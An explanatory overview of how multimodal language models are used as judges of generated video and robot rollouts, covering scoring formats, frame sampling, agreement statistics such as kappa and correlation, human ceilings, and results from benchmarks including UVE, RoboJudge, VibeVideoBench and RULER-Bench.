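# How reliable are GPT-4-class language models as judges of generated video and simulated outcomes, and what are the risks of a single proprietary judge?

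## How does a language model judge a video or a simulated outcome?

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Researchers first used model judges on chatbots' written answers. Many benchmarks for video generators and simulated robots now use multimodal models as judges. These are language models that also take images, video frames or sound as input. The system under test, which produces the outputs, may be a video generator, a simulator or an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, step by step). In many benchmarks a single commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, does all the scoring, so the leaderboard's usefulness depends on how well that model judges.

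### Clips, rollouts and procedures

A text-to-video product turns a typed prompt into a clip, which mostly has to look right and match the prompt. *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits these requirements into 15 aspects, including flicker, lighting, body structure (a person with three eyes fails) and whether the motion matches the prompt.

A rollout is one simulated run of a task, often a generated video of a robot or a hand acting. Robotics researchers hope to use rollouts for planning and for training robots, so they need to know whether the physics is realistic and whether the robot did the task. A video can do well on one and badly on the other. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 800 such videos. In one, a gripper moves almost faultlessly but never finishes packing. Human raters gave the video 4 out of 5 for physics and 2 out of 5 for following the instruction.

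When a video shows a procedure, the order of the steps also matters. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a video generator a picture of a real laboratory bench and a written instruction, from which it must produce a video demonstrating the work. The harder tasks contain four to ten actions, with at least one step that depends on another. A video can show every tube and pipette convincingly and still be useless as instruction if a step is missing or comes too early.

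### Why use a model at all?

Human judgments remain the reference, but collecting them takes a lot of work. To label their 800 videos, Ma and colleagues recruited 20 graduate-level annotators and put them through four practice rounds of 100 videos each. Each video then needed an annotator, a reviewer and an expert who settled the final score. This process is too slow for a team that wants to compare ten versions of a generator within a few days.

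Formulas take little compute, and researchers used them to score videos long before they had model judges. Some formulas compare a generated video with a reference recording, using either raw pixels or features extracted by a vision network; others measure picture quality. Comparing with a reference can mislead because a robot can do a task correctly in many ways, most of which look unlike the reference, and a video that matches the reference almost everywhere may be wrong in the few pixels that matter. Ma and colleagues measured how well several of these metrics correlate with human ratings of physical realism, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A pixel-consistency metric reached 0.155. The best metric they report in detail, a similarity score from the vision network DINO, reached 0.392.

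Researchers can also train a specialised scorer on human ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers agree with human judgments more closely than the formulas do, but argue that every new aspect or changed standard requires new ratings and retraining. With a general multimodal model, researchers can rewrite the prompt instead.

### From chat answers to video

The current method of using language models as judges dates from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human evaluation, which they called "exceptionally slow and costly". They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from chatbots and had GPT-4 grade them. GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, credit this work with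 popularising the method and observe that most later chat benchmarks built one particular closed model into their code.

Within months, the approach was extended to images using GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures as input. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) reports an early trial of it on generated images. The model's total scores broadly followed those of human raters, but it was poor at spotting visual errors and gave higher marks for clarity than they did. By 2025, Wang and colleagues could test 18 multimodal models, including GPT-4o, on generated video.

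"GPT-4-class" is an informal label for GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and rival models of similar ability released from 2023 to early 2025. Much of the published evidence comes from using these models as judges, but benchmark makers have now largely stopped using them, and OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write code that renders a finished video with sound, combines GPT-5.6 Sol with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. Judges need not be the newest models available, and the newer GPT-6 Astra appears there only as a system under test.

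### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose a video generator receives a picture of a table with a robot arm, a bottle and a square pad, and the instruction to put the bottle on the pad. In the six-second video it produces, the gripper picks up the bottle and sets it down a finger's width to the side of the pad. The example is invented, but the settings below are those of Ma and colleagues.

The judge first receives a prompt with a rubric. Ma and colleagues tell it to act as a strict evaluator and to check whether the arm is the one in the opening frame, whether it handles the right object, and whether it reaches the goal rather than just approaching it. The rubric defines each score, from 1 (unrelated, or task not performed) through 3 (partial completion) to 5 (full, correct completion). A separate prompt covers physical realism and leaves out the task instruction, so a robot that does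 the wrong task in a physically realistic way can still get full marks for physics.

The six-second video contains 144 frames, at 24 frames per second. The software then picks four frames from each second and sends the resulting 24 images to the judge in order. It never sends more than 32 images, so it samples videos longer than eight seconds at fewer than four frames per second.

The judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and it must cite visual evidence for each criterion. If it reads the video correctly, it writes that the arm and the bottle are correct but that the bottle ends up beside the pad, and it gives a 2 or a 3. It may instead write that the bottle rests on the pad and give a 5. Ma and colleagues show an example of this error in which the model Qwen3-VL-32B reports a successful placement, although the bottle in the video lands beside the target pad.

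A short program then extracts the score, so the reply must follow a fixed format, in this case a data record with one field for the reasoning and one for a whole number from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues had their judges put the verdict in double square brackets for the same reason. In one of their tests, the weaker judges got the format wrong in up to 3.8% of cases, while GPT-4 made no format errors. The program does not check the reasoning against the video, so it can't detect a mistaken score. A person who reads the explanation later can catch the error, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage of model judges over bare metrics. However, a benchmark produces so many explanations that few people will read many of them.

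Finally, the benchmark makers average the judge's scores. Zheng and colleagues' chat benchmark averages 160 scores per chatbot, one for each part of each question. A video benchmark averages the scores across its prompts, and the leaderboard shows the resulting average.

### Three formats for the verdict

The bottle example uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives one output a score on a scale. This format needs the fewest verdicts, one per video, but the judge must apply the same standard throughout, so that a 3 for the first video means the same as a 3 for the five-hundredth. Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two outputs and are likely to change if a different model is the judge.

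Wang and colleagues get a finer scale without asking for a number at all. They put a yes-or-no question about the video to the model and look up the probability it assigns to each of the two words as its next output. The score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the video scores 0.75. The method works only if the user can access those probabilities.

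In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. For the bottle, it would see the videos of two generators side by side and would not need to decide what a score of 3 means. Wang and colleagues allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or both are equally bad. Without the last option, a bottle that lands just off the pad would beat one that falls on the floor, and the result would not show that both robots failed. Another drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per prompt for ten systems to 190 for twenty.

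The two formats can be mixed. Lushtaku and colleagues have the judge read two chatbot answers together and score each from 0 to 10, then turn the difference into a probability that answer B is the better one:

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A))).

Equal scores give 0.5. An 8 for B against a 5 for A gives about 0.71, so a three-point lead counts as a fairly strong preference but not a certain win. The choice of format can also change the result. In the 2023 trial on generated images, GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts agreed with its pointwise scores in only 41% of cases.

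A rubric check is one yes-or-no question about an output, written before anyone has seen the output. For the bottle, two questions might be whether its whole base stands on the pad in the last frame and whether the gripper has let go. For each question, the judge only has to find one visible fact. Much of the difficulty shifts to writing the questions. Fu and colleagues have a language model draft them and human experts review them, which yields 3,229 questions for 204 laboratory tasks. Diao and colleagues include the correct content in each question because their judges never see the agents' source material.

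Someone must then turn a column of yeses and noes into a score, and this step involves more choice than it seems to. Fu and colleagues let the judge answer YES, NO or UNJUDGEABLE, and on the core questions they count an unjudgeable item against the video. The score for one video is

S = S_core × C × G_scene × G_safety.

S_core is the geometric mean of four scores, for objects, actions, states and physics, so one very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. C depends on the critical questions, which cover what the procedure needs to succeed. It is 1 if the video passes them all, 0.5 if it misses one and 0 if it misses two or more. The two G terms are 1 unless the scene breaks up or the video shows something unsafe, in which case the corresponding term is 0. A video with a core score of 80 therefore falls to 40 after one critical miss and to 0 after two.

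Diao and colleagues illustrate how much this choice can matter with one of their tasks, a Super Mario level with 59 checks. A video in which Mario touches the mushroom but doesn't grow can pass the other 58, for a pass rate of 98%. Their strict measure counts the same video as a failure because it requires every core check to pass.

### What the judge does not see or hear

A judge that receives frames sees only still images sampled from the video. If the software takes k evenly spaced frames from a video of L seconds, the frames are L/k seconds apart, and the judge cannot directly see anything that begins and ends between two frames. At four frames per second, the gap is a quarter of a second, so a glitch that lasts a tenth of a second, such as the gripper passing through the bottle, has about a 40% chance of appearing in at least one frame. As *Caved or Convinced* (2026) points out, the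 frames also show which of two events came first only if both events appear in them, which is an obvious concern when judging procedures.

Tests of video understanding confirm that the gaps between sampled frames can matter. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions whose answers depend on a brief event, usually one of a second or less. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, but eight or sixteen brought no further gain. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), models had to keep track of a bouncing ball, and supplying frames centred on every bounce raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. A judge doesn't get such frames, because nobody has marked the important moments in advance.

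Benchmark scores seem much less sensitive to the sampling rate. When Ma and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 as a judge at two, four and eight frames per second, its correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.62. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) likewise reports only slight changes in its scores across the same three rates. This is probably because most faults in generated video, such as a melted hand or a bottle beside the pad, persist long enough to appear in the sampled frames. Sparse sampling would therefore be more likely to distort a verdict on one video with a brief, decisive event than an average over hundreds of videos.

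Many judges take no audio. This hardly matters for a robot and a bottle, but about half of Diao and colleagues' tasks require speech. They give the two Gemini judges the whole file, including the soundtrack, though even these judges sample the picture at four frames per second or fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 24 to 300 still frames without sound, so they send the audio questions to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and pass its observations to GPT-5.6 Sol as text.

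Better input would not eliminate all errors. Liu and colleagues had people review the same frames that several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had received at eight frames per second. For each model, the reviewers found enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, but the models answered between 21% and 32% of those questions correctly.

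## How is agreement between a judge and people measured?

Researchers estimate how often a judge errs by asking people to assess some of the same outputs and comparing the verdicts. Item-level agreement is how often the judge and people agree on a single video or pair of videos. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole systems matches the human ranking. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other, as the October 2026 results of VibeVideoBench show.

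Diao and colleagues ran nine agent systems from six labs on its 239 tasks. The 2,151 runs produced 1,927 playable videos. Three judge panels assessed every playable video independently: Gemini 4 Argon alone (the Argon panel), Gemini 3.8 Flash alone (the Flash panel), and GPT-5.6 Sol together with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash (the Sol panel). Each panel answered the rubric checks, about 54 per task, and scored five aspects of quality from 1 to 5. The mean of the five scores is the video's overall score.

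Human annotators saw the task prompt and two videos made for it, without knowing which systems had made them. They could choose either video, call a tie or mark both as bad. Diao and colleagues ranked the systems by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the clear choices. The model gives each system a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how often one system beats the other. Annotators compared only playable videos, so the ranking doesn't measure how often a system fails to produce one.

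| What is compared | One panel with another | Mean of the three panels with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the nine systems (Spearman correlation) | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Order of two videos for the same task | 66% to 70% | 73% |
| Overall score of one video (Pearson correlation) | 0.44 to 0.50 | no human scores |
| Verdict on one rubric check (Cohen's kappa) | 0.42 to 0.54 | no human verdicts |

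The panels' average ranks systems almost exactly as people do, but in about a quarter of pairs it picks the video that people did not prefer. Each row uses a different measure, and each measure can mislead in a different way.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. The Argon and Flash panels agreed on 94.6% of the rubric checks that both decided, but the Argon panel passed 90.9% of checks and the Flash panel 95.7%. If both had passed checks at random at those rates, they would both have passed 0.909 × 0.957 = 87.0% of the checks and both failed 0.091 × 0.043 = 0.4%, which adds up to 87.4% agreement by chance alone.

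Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the two panels, it is (0.946 − 0.874) / (1 − 0.874) = 0.57. Diao and colleagues report 0.54. The values probably differ slightly because the published pass rates are averages over systems and include checks that only one panel decided.

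At these rates, out of 1,000 checks, the Argon panel would mark 91 as failed and the Flash panel 43, with about 40 marked by both. At least one panel would therefore mark about 94 checks as failed, and the two would agree on fewer than half of those. This disagreement matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know what went wrong in a video, but the 94.6% agreement rate does not show it.

Kappa can also mislead, because the same value can describe very different situations. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of chatbot answers. They agreed on only 76% of questions, yet their kappa was 0.51, close to that of the two video panels, because chance would have produced agreement on only about half the questions. When nearly every item gets the same verdict, kappa can fall to zero even though the judge is rarely wrong. *Autorubric* (2026)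 reports this for a grading criterion that about 93% of answers met. *AdversaBench* (2026) notes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990.

Some researchers therefore drop kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement and two alternatives, one of which, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half when there are two possible verdicts. The Argon and Flash panels would score 0.89 on PABAK. It is not clearly better than kappa, because the panels get nearly full credit for giving a "pass" verdict on checks that almost every video passes.

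Kappa also falls when one judge is stricter than the other, even if they agree on which outputs are worst. The Flash panel fails only 43 checks in 1,000 and the Argon panel fails 91, so they must disagree on at least 48, and kappa cannot exceed 0.62. A kappa in the 0.50s therefore indicates better agreement here than it would if the maximum were 1. Readers can make this comparison only if a benchmark publishes each judge's pass rate along with kappa.

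### Correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The Spearman correlation does the same for ranks. If there are no ties, n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

In VibeVideoBench, the ranking from the panels' average differs from the annotators' ranking only in the last two places, so d is 1 for two systems and 0 for the other seven. This gives 1 − 12/720 = 0.983, which the paper reports as 0.98.

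A judge's scores can correlate well with people's even when they are wrong. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, notes that this can happen when a judge is too strict by a constant amount. The same is true of a judge that is too lenient. In *StudioBench*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to score films that seven models had produced with generation and editing tools. The judge's scores were on average 5.6 points out of 100 higher than the human raters', but the Pearson correlation across the seven models was 0.997. One model scored far below the rest, which can inflate a Pearson correlation, but the published averages still correlate at about 0.98 without it.

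A judge can also pass a test based on correlation but fail one based on kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models and found that 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human judgments. Of those, only 27 also passed a test based on kappa.

The Spearman correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between models. The VibeVideoBench panels gave GPT-5.6 Sol's videos an average of 3.735 and GLM-5.3-Flash's 3.736, which is practically a tie. The annotators' ratings put Sol 200 points behind GLM on a chess-style Elo scale, which means they would prefer GLM's video about three times out of four. This difference doesn't lower the correlation of 0.98, because Sol is below GLM in both rankings. If the panels had scored Sol 0.002 higher, the two would have swapped places and the correlation would have dropped to 0.95.

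A more serious problem is that a judge can evidently rank videos sensibly without being able to tell whether any of them is good enough to use. The panels gave videos in pairs that annotators marked "both bad" an average score of 3.81, compared with 3.83 for videos in pairs with a clear winner. Both videos scored below 3.5 in only 4% of the "both bad" pairs.

### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same output as people do, so guessing gives 50%. The result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. The panels' average scores agreed with annotators 63% of the time when the scores for two videos differed by less than 0.2, as they did for about a third of pairs, and 86% of the time when they differed by 0.5 or more. A study that mainly compares strong systems with weak ones will therefore report higher accuracy than one that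 compares near-equals, even with the same judge.

How ties are counted can change the result even more. The Flash panel and the average of all three panels both agreed with annotators on 73.3% of pairs, but this figure leaves out pairs to which the judge gave equal scores. Among pairs on which annotators had a clear preference, the Flash panel gave equal scores to 46%, and the three-panel average to only 6%. If every such tie counts as an error, the Flash panel's accuracy falls to about 40% and the average's to about 69%.

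Agreement between people depends just as much on whether ties are counted. In the 2023 study that popularised model judges, people agreed with one another about 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them, according to figures cited in *MindTailor* (2026). Judge-human agreement can therefore be meaningfully compared with agreement between people only if both figures include ties or both exclude them.

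### Running the same judge twice

Test-retest consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it assesses the same output again. Researchers like this measure because it requires no human labels. Yagubyan ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times with each of the two small GPT-4-class judges. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and on one question more than half did. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so reversals may be less common on ordinary benchmarks. In this set, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time.

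A judge that gives the same score every time may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight models score 300 written answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3% of the answers, and its correlation with the human average was 0.340. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain these low correlations, because their scores correlated at 0.967 with one another.

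Low consistency does limit how much anyone should read into one score. When Xu and colleagues ran their film judge twice, it assigned the same level on 87% of the individual quality measures, and a film's overall score changed by 4.5 points out of 100 on average. Diao and colleagues had the Argon panel reassess 30 videos after a re-encoding that should have made no difference. Scores rose by 0.12 on average, and they concluded that a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 between two single videos is within the judge's noise. This is consistent with the poor accuracy found when scores differ by less than 0.2.

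### Why a good ranking can come from unreliable verdicts

Random errors vary from one video to the next and mostly cancel out over many videos. If a judge's errors on single videos are independent and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s, the typical error of its average score over n videos is s/√n.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.6 points on the five-point scale and one system is really 0.3 points better than another on every task. When the judge compares one video from each system, the two errors combine to about 0.85 points, much more than the real difference. If the errors are normally distributed, the judge would choose the better video only about 64% of the time. If it scores 239 videos from each system, the error of each average falls to 0.6/√239, or about 0.04, and the error of the difference is about 0.055. The real difference is more than five times as large, so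 the judge would almost never put the two systems in the wrong order.

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and they are dangerous when they favour particular systems. Suppose the judge also gives every video from the weaker system 0.3 points too many, perhaps because it overrates a visual style that the system always uses. The two systems will then appear equally good, whether the benchmark has 239 tasks or 239,000. Extra points that go equally to every system, like most of the 5.6 points in StudioBench, don't change the ranking.

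VibeVideoBench shows signs of both random and systematic error. The low agreement on close pairs is what random error would produce. But the panels' disagreements with people are concentrated on two systems. Annotators preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the panels did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points more often. Adding tasks would probably not remove these differences.

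Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested agreement more directly by having five judges reassess 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. All five agreed poorly with the individual votes, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.30. Yet Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of 0.30, put 34 of the 36 possible system pairs in the human order. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, put 21 in that order, barely more than guessing would. Users had a clear preference in 23 of the system pairs. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference for 22 of them. Luna failed to do so for 16 at every sample size tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim had switched off Luna's reasoning, which may explain its poor results.

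Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. Those whose errors were spread evenly over all pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those whose errors were concentrated on pairs with an obvious winner. Accuracy on close pairs still matters when a leaderboard is meant to separate two leading systems of nearly equal quality.

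Averaging ratings raises agreement only if the individual ratings contain some shared signal. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and people rated the behaviour of 25 chatbots. Averaging the ratings for each chatbot raised agreement substantially, but agreement on how deferential a chatbot was remained poor.

The 0.98 ranking correlation in VibeVideoBench is based on nine systems. Han and Kim found that with nine systems, a ranking correlation cannot by itself distinguish random from systematic disagreement. The human ranking is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 lead, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol come last, and the data cannot separate neighbours among the five systems in between. The evidence for these broad tiers is good, but the nearly perfect match in the exact order is partly due to luck.

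### The human ceiling

People disagree about videos, so a judge cannot be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other. This limit is called the human ceiling. If two people choose the same video 74% of the time, a judge that agrees with people 72% of the time does so nearly as often as another person would, although 72% looks mediocre on its own.

StudioBench reports roughly the same numbers. Three people rated each of its 771 films, which came from 116 tasks. Excluding ties, the judge ranked two films for the same task in the same order as the raters 72.3% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 73.7% of the time. VibeVideoBench's 73% is similar, although its videos and annotators were different. The StudioBench test was not entirely independent, because Xu and colleagues had used 27 of the 116 tasks to set the judge's scoring thresholds.

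How well human raters agree with each other, which limits how well a judge can agree with them, varies with the question. On whether speech was intelligible, the StudioBench judge had a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more) of 0.52 with individual raters, compared with 0.55 between raters. On motion and camera work, the judge reached only 0.14, compared with 0.37 between raters. Agreement on lip sync was low for both, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.24 between raters. The judge's overall score agrees with raters almost as well as they agree with each other, but some of its component scores fall short of that level.

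A common way to estimate the human ceiling, described in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), is to leave out one rater at a time and correlate that person's scores with the average of the others. This measures how well a typical individual agrees with the other raters. A judge can exceed this ceiling without understanding the outputs any better, just because its scores are less noisy than one person's. The paper therefore adds a second ceiling for a judge with no noise of its own, based on the reliability of the averaged human ratings.

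Judges also tend to correlate better with the average of several raters than with individual raters, because the raters' personal quirks partly cancel out. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with five judges, including GPT-4, that scored answers in eight Indian languages. On a rubric with checkable requirements, the judges' correlation with individual raters was 0.418, and the raters' correlation with each other was 0.474. Comparing the judges with the average of three raters raised their correlation to 0.519, which would have made them look better than people. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by holding out one rater and comparing both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. StudioBench has a slight mismatch of this kind, because its within-task correlations compare the judge with three raters (0.656) but each person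 with only two (0.692).

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, makes a less fair comparison. The average of its three judges correlates at 0.78 with the average of three people, which it sets against a correlation of about 0.71 between single people. But averaging helps people too. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, if single raters correlate at r, two separate groups of k such raters should correlate at

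k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For three raters and r = 0.71, that is 0.88. The three judges are therefore useful, but a second group of three people would probably do clearly better.

Judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so agreement among judges can't replace a human ceiling. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, judges rating whether answers were linguistically acceptable correlated at 0.356 with each other, almost the same as people did (0.357), but at only 0.207 with people. The judges seem to have shared a standard that the human raters didn't. The close match between the VibeVideoBench panels' rankings would therefore be weak evidence without the annotators' choices to support it.

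## How well do judges agree with people on generated video?

GPT-4-class judges did poorly at matching human judgments of individual video pairs. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare two videos on one aspect, its choice among four answers matched the human label 50.2% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 25% of the time, and people who tried a sample of the same pairs reached 88.0%. The strongest model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 54.6%.

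The test used 2,411 pairs, or about 160 for each of the 15 aspects, and the results varied widely between aspects.

| Aspect | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Objects and scene match the prompt | 61.4% | 92.0% |
| Flicker | 59.8% | 92.0% |
| Motion matches the prompt | 57.0% | 84.7% |
| Body and object structure | 41.0% | 88.0% |
| Consistent appearance over time | 38.9% | 90.0% |
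| Amount of camera motion | 38.8% | 87.3% |
| Natural motion | 31.8% | 78.7% |

GPT-4o did best on aesthetics and was barely better than guessing on natural motion. It may have done well on aesthetics partly because Wang and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves and kept only those they felt confident about, so the remaining differences in beauty were probably obvious. The motion pairs were chosen the same way, so GPT-4o did poorly on motion even though people could see a clear difference.

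GPT-4o did better when it scored each video separately and Wang and colleagues compared the two scores. It averaged 75.7%, against 48.6% for random scores. For consistent appearance it reached 79.8%, twice its result in direct comparison. Its score for natural motion stayed close to chance, at 54.0% against 48.2% for random scores. Video-LLaVA, a small and much weaker open-weight model, got 55.5% on that aspect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its video encoder, since most of the other models process a video frame by frame.

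These judges could still distinguish good generators from bad ones. Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with people on only 51.6% of pairs, but its average scores clearly separated two newer generators, Movie Gen Video and HunyuanVideo, from two older ones. On quality over time, however, it scored HunyuanVideo slightly above Movie Gen Video, while people rated Movie Gen Video as better or equally good in 96.6% of its comparisons and HunyuanVideo in 86.6%.

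### Two benchmarks that report close agreement

*Video-Bench* (2025) also uses GPT-4o and reports much closer agreement, partly because GPT-4o doesn't give a score straight away. To check whether a video matches its prompt, GPT-4o first describes the video. GPT-4o-mini then writes questions about details the description may have missed, and GPT-4o rewatches the video to answer them before giving a score. For visual quality, GPT-4o views several videos for the same prompt together. When it scored them one at a time, it often gave them all the same middling mark.

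Ten annotators gave 35,196 ratings, four per video, covering seven generators. The judge's Spearman correlation with the human ratings was between 0.72 and 0.75 on all five aspects of prompt match, including objects, colours and actions. It was 0.73 for the technical quality of the image and 0.70 for aesthetics, but only 0.51 for motion. For consistency over time, it was 0.40 in the main results and 0.53 in a later comparison in the same paper.

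*Video-Bench* also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with more than two raters and with graded scores. Alpha averaged 0.52 between people and 0.50 between the judge and people. The paper describes these averages as on par, but they combine two different results. On prompt match, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well (0.37 to 0.55). On motion and on consistency over time, people agreed with each other better, at 0.57, but the judge's agreement with them was only 0.48. Without the question chain and the comparison videos, GPT-4o's average fell to 0.41, and its alpha for whether the scene matched the prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.11.

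*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o a smaller role. GPT-4o writes some of the questions and describes what a physical event should look like, but two small open-weight models do the judging. LLaVA-Video-7B answers questions about the video or captions it, and Qwen2.5-7B compares the caption with the prompt. Several of the 18 dimensions use no language model. To validate the scores, people compared videos from four generators, and the paper correlates each generator's win rate among people with its win rate in the benchmark. The correlations run from 0.82 to 0.99 for the dimensions covering human figures, creativity and physics.

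Each of these correlations is based on only four generators, so one outlier can inflate it. For human anatomy, which trained detectors score, the published correlation is 0.95, but the rank correlation of the same figures is only 0.4. The benchmark ranks HunyuanVideo first, while people rank it third. The published correlation is high because people and the benchmark both place CogVideoX-1.5 far behind the other three. For mechanics, which LLaVA-Video-7B judges, the correlation is 0.94 even though people hardly distinguished the generators. The generators' win rates range from 48.8% to 51.2% when people judge and from 43.5% to 57.6% on the benchmark.

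### GPT-4o and its successors on the same videos

*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares nine models as judges against the same human answers. The benchmark tests whether video generators follow rules, from chemical reactions to chess, and scores each video with a checklist whose questions are answered good, medium or bad. People and all nine models answered the same 813 questions about 80 videos.

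| Judge | Same answer as people | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.1% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.73 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 76.3% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.7% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.1% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.4% | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 68.2% | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.3% | 0.51 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made just over half as many errors as GPT-4o, but a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-5 came out after o3 and did worse, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were no more accurate than GPT-4o, which was more than a year older. The test used only 80 videos, so gaps of one or two points between models mean very little.

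A judge's ranking also depends on the measure. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 was third in accuracy and last in correlation. This could happen if it gave the most common answer too readily, since that answer would often be right but would do little to separate good videos from bad ones.

### The judges of 2026

Agreement figures from 2026 look much higher. Zeng, An and colleagues (2026) report in *Loupe* that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority vote of five people, who could not choose a tie, on 87.7% of 300 pairs of videos. Loupe is an agent that searches the web for facts and reference images and then writes a detailed prompt for a video generator. In each pair, one video came from the user's original request and the other from Loupe's prompt.

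The figure is high in large part because the pairs were one-sided. People chose Loupe's video 82.3% of the time, so a rule that always picked it would have matched about 82% of their individual choices, and probably at least as large a share of the majority votes.

| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with the majority | People choose Loupe's video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct appearance of people and things | 90.0% | 89.0% |
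| Faithfulness to the request | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| Actions, their order and continuity | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| Aesthetics | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| Overall | 87.7% | 82.3% |

It is hard to tell from these results which dimension the judge handles best. Its agreement with people was lowest on aesthetics, but always choosing Loupe would also have worked least well there, and the judge beat that rule by 12 points. On correct appearance, where agreement was highest, it beat the rule by only one point. The results do show that the judge would nearly always have reached the right conclusion about whether Loupe helps.

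*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) compared six generators on 50 prompts, which gave 750 pairs of videos. Seven people made 2,696 comparisons and agreed with one another 66.9% of the time on average. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each video separately from 1 to 5 on ten questions for each relevant dimension, giving 47,160 answers in all. The video with the higher average won the pair.

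The judge ranked the six generators in the same order as people did, a Spearman correlation of 1.000. Six systems can be ordered in 720 ways, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the judge can distinguish generators of similar quality. The human data support three tiers of generators, and Inbasekar and colleagues interpret the perfect correlation as agreement on those tiers.

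Inbasekar and colleagues' frame sampling also limits how well the judge can assess motion. To score smoothness, flicker, physics and human movement, it receives about a dozen frames from the first 60, which cover roughly the first two seconds of a five-to-eight-second video. The researchers argue that motion faults are most apparent when an action starts, but a character's legs merging in the fourth second would not lower the video's score on these dimensions.

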